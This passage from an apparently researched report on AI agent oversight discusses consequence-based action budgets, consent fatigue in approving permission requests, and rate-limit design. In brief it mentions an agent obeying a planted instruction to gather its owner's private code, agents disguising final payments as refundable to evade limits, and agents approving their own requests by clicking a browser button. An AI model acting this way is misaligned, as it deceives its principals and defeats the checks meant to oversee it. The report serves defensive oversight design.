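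Parkinson and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that obeys a planted instruction to collect its owner's private code. The agent gets temporary access to eight projects before the next one becomes too expensive. Its owner then receives a single request for access to 22 more, which looks very odd for an agent that was supposed to summarize bug reports. The numbers in this example were chosen for illustration, and it is not yet known how well the method works in practice.

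In Mohammadi's simulation, charging by potential loss let the agents complete 1.8 times as much business as a cap on the face value of their purchases did. But when the charges were half what they should have been, the company exceeded its limit in 32% of runs. When dishonest agents passed off final payments as refundable, it exceeded the limit in 77%. Charges that are too high block useful work, but at least people notice and complain.

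A single points budget also lets an agent use the points it saves on harmless actions for harmful ones. *Bounded Agents* (2026) instead proposes six separate ceilings, including one on irreversible effects. An agent that has read very little still couldn't delete more than that ceiling allows.

Most of these scales measure what the principal could lose, so they would charge almost nothing for the diner's thirty restaurant bookings on the same evening. A service that wants to protect restaurants, reviewers or other customers has to base its charges on what they could lose too.

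### Approval by habit

If risky actions need approval, somebody has to read the requests. Twenty agents that each take 200 actions a day take 4,000 in total. The principal gets 40 requests a day if 1% of those actions need approval, and 200 if 5% do. At that volume people tend to approve out of habit, which South calls *consent fatigue*.

The best evidence comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment to see whether 1,053 paid software testers would reject a dangerous one. Partway through a coding session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected the command, while an automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate was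 about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic was arguing for its own automated reviewer. But the decline during the session is hard to explain without fatigue or habit. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) supports the same explanation, though it had only 16 participants, 13 of whom said they chose "Always Allow" just to stop the requests.

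People could instead set rules in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three methods with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each participant supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

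| Method | Requests the person saw | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18 | 60% |
| Automated review, which passes doubtful actions to the person | 10 | 54% |
| Rules the person set in advance | 10.9 | 40% |

The rules did worst, mainly because participants avoided deciding in advance. For each kind of action, they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" 81% of the time. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the rules, participants had approved 133 when asked. The gap between rules and automated review could be due to chance, and Yan added some participants to the rules group later, so the assignment wasn't fully random.

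The people in this study blocked far more than Anthropic's testers did. They saw at most 18 requests, in plain language, while the testers saw technical commands in the middle of other work. Someone with twenty agents is probably in a situation closer to that of the testers.

### Fewer and better questions

South proposes that the principal or an administrator set limits once, such as a budget, the data agents may use and the number of calls they may make. The system then enforces those limits without asking for approval. Yan's results suggest that the settings should be firm, since an "ask" rule only postpones the decision.

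For unusual or risky actions, South recommends *out-of-band approval*, which sends the request to a separate device such as the principal's phone. The request can include an explanation of what the agent wants to do, and the agent can continue with other work while it waits. Using a separate device also stops an agent from approving its own request by clicking a button in the browser, as Hossen's agents did.

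*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also concludes that people can't approve every action. It recommends matching oversight to the risk and reversibility of each action, and loosening it for agents that have proved reliable. But if one agent's good record also loosens oversight of nineteen new agents on the same account, the principal gives up a lot of control based on little evidence.

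People seem to take larger decisions more seriously. In Anthropic's figures, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections are probably requests for a better plan rather than safety decisions. Still, a principal could sensibly approve one plan and one budget for all twenty agents and deal only with exceptions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a request screen that links an action to the agent's earlier ones and shows their combined consequences. This would help when twenty agents each ask for something small.

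### What each design costs

| Design | What the service counts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate agent identities | Each agent's actions | The account's total grows if each agent gets a new allowance |
| Two-level limit | Each agent's actions and the account's total | Useful work has to wait at busy times |
| Charges by consequence | Estimated harm | Somebody has to set the charges, and mistakes can be expensive |
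| Human approval | Actions above a certain risk | It uses up the principal's attention |
| Automated review | Actions that look dangerous | It misses some, and may miss the same one for every agent |

A service can combine these designs, but each works less well if agents use the person's own login. In the example above, such an agent could use some of the 80 actions reserved for the person. It would have no baseline of its own, and the 100-action limit wouldn't apply to it.

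The service could still enforce the account's total limit of 400 actions an hour, because it can count actions without knowing who took them. That is a strong reason to set this limit first. The service can also give agents a reason to identify themselves, for example by allowing only 80 of those actions without an agent credential. But a person working quickly by hand would also have to stop at 80.

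Tight limits can also remove much of the benefit of using agents. With a shared limit of 320, ten agents get no more done than four, even if the extra work would harm nobody. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that too small a budget makes an agent useless, and that an attacker could use up the budget to block real work. Weighting each action by its consequences helps, because a service can then allow thousands of harmless reads while tightly limiting messages and deletions.

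Some services will sell larger allowances, as GitLab plans to. This is reasonable when the limit protects servers, because the payment can buy more of them. It is much harder to defend when the limit protects something that the payment doesn't increase, such as tennis courts or volunteer reviewers' time. If the city sold extra booking rights, a rich resident could still book 100 hours a week. Services could sell computing capacity but keep the same cap for everyone on actions that use up a shared supply or other people's attention.

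Privacy becomes a problem when a limit has to cover several services. One website can count a customer's agents together without learning about the customer's other accounts. But to stop a diner from booking thirty tables through thirty websites, the restaurants would need to know that the bookings came from the same person. South warns that the records needed to hold agents accountable could also be used to track people across services and build detailed profiles of them.

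Cryptography may let a service limit each person's use without learning who they are. South describes methods that let an agent prove one fact, such as that it has permission to see a medical record, without revealing its identity. An agent might similarly prove that it holds one of the four bookings a diner may make that evening, without identifying the diner. Some organization would still have to make sure that each person gets only one set of four, and South considers it a significant challenge to fit such methods into existing identity systems and regulations.
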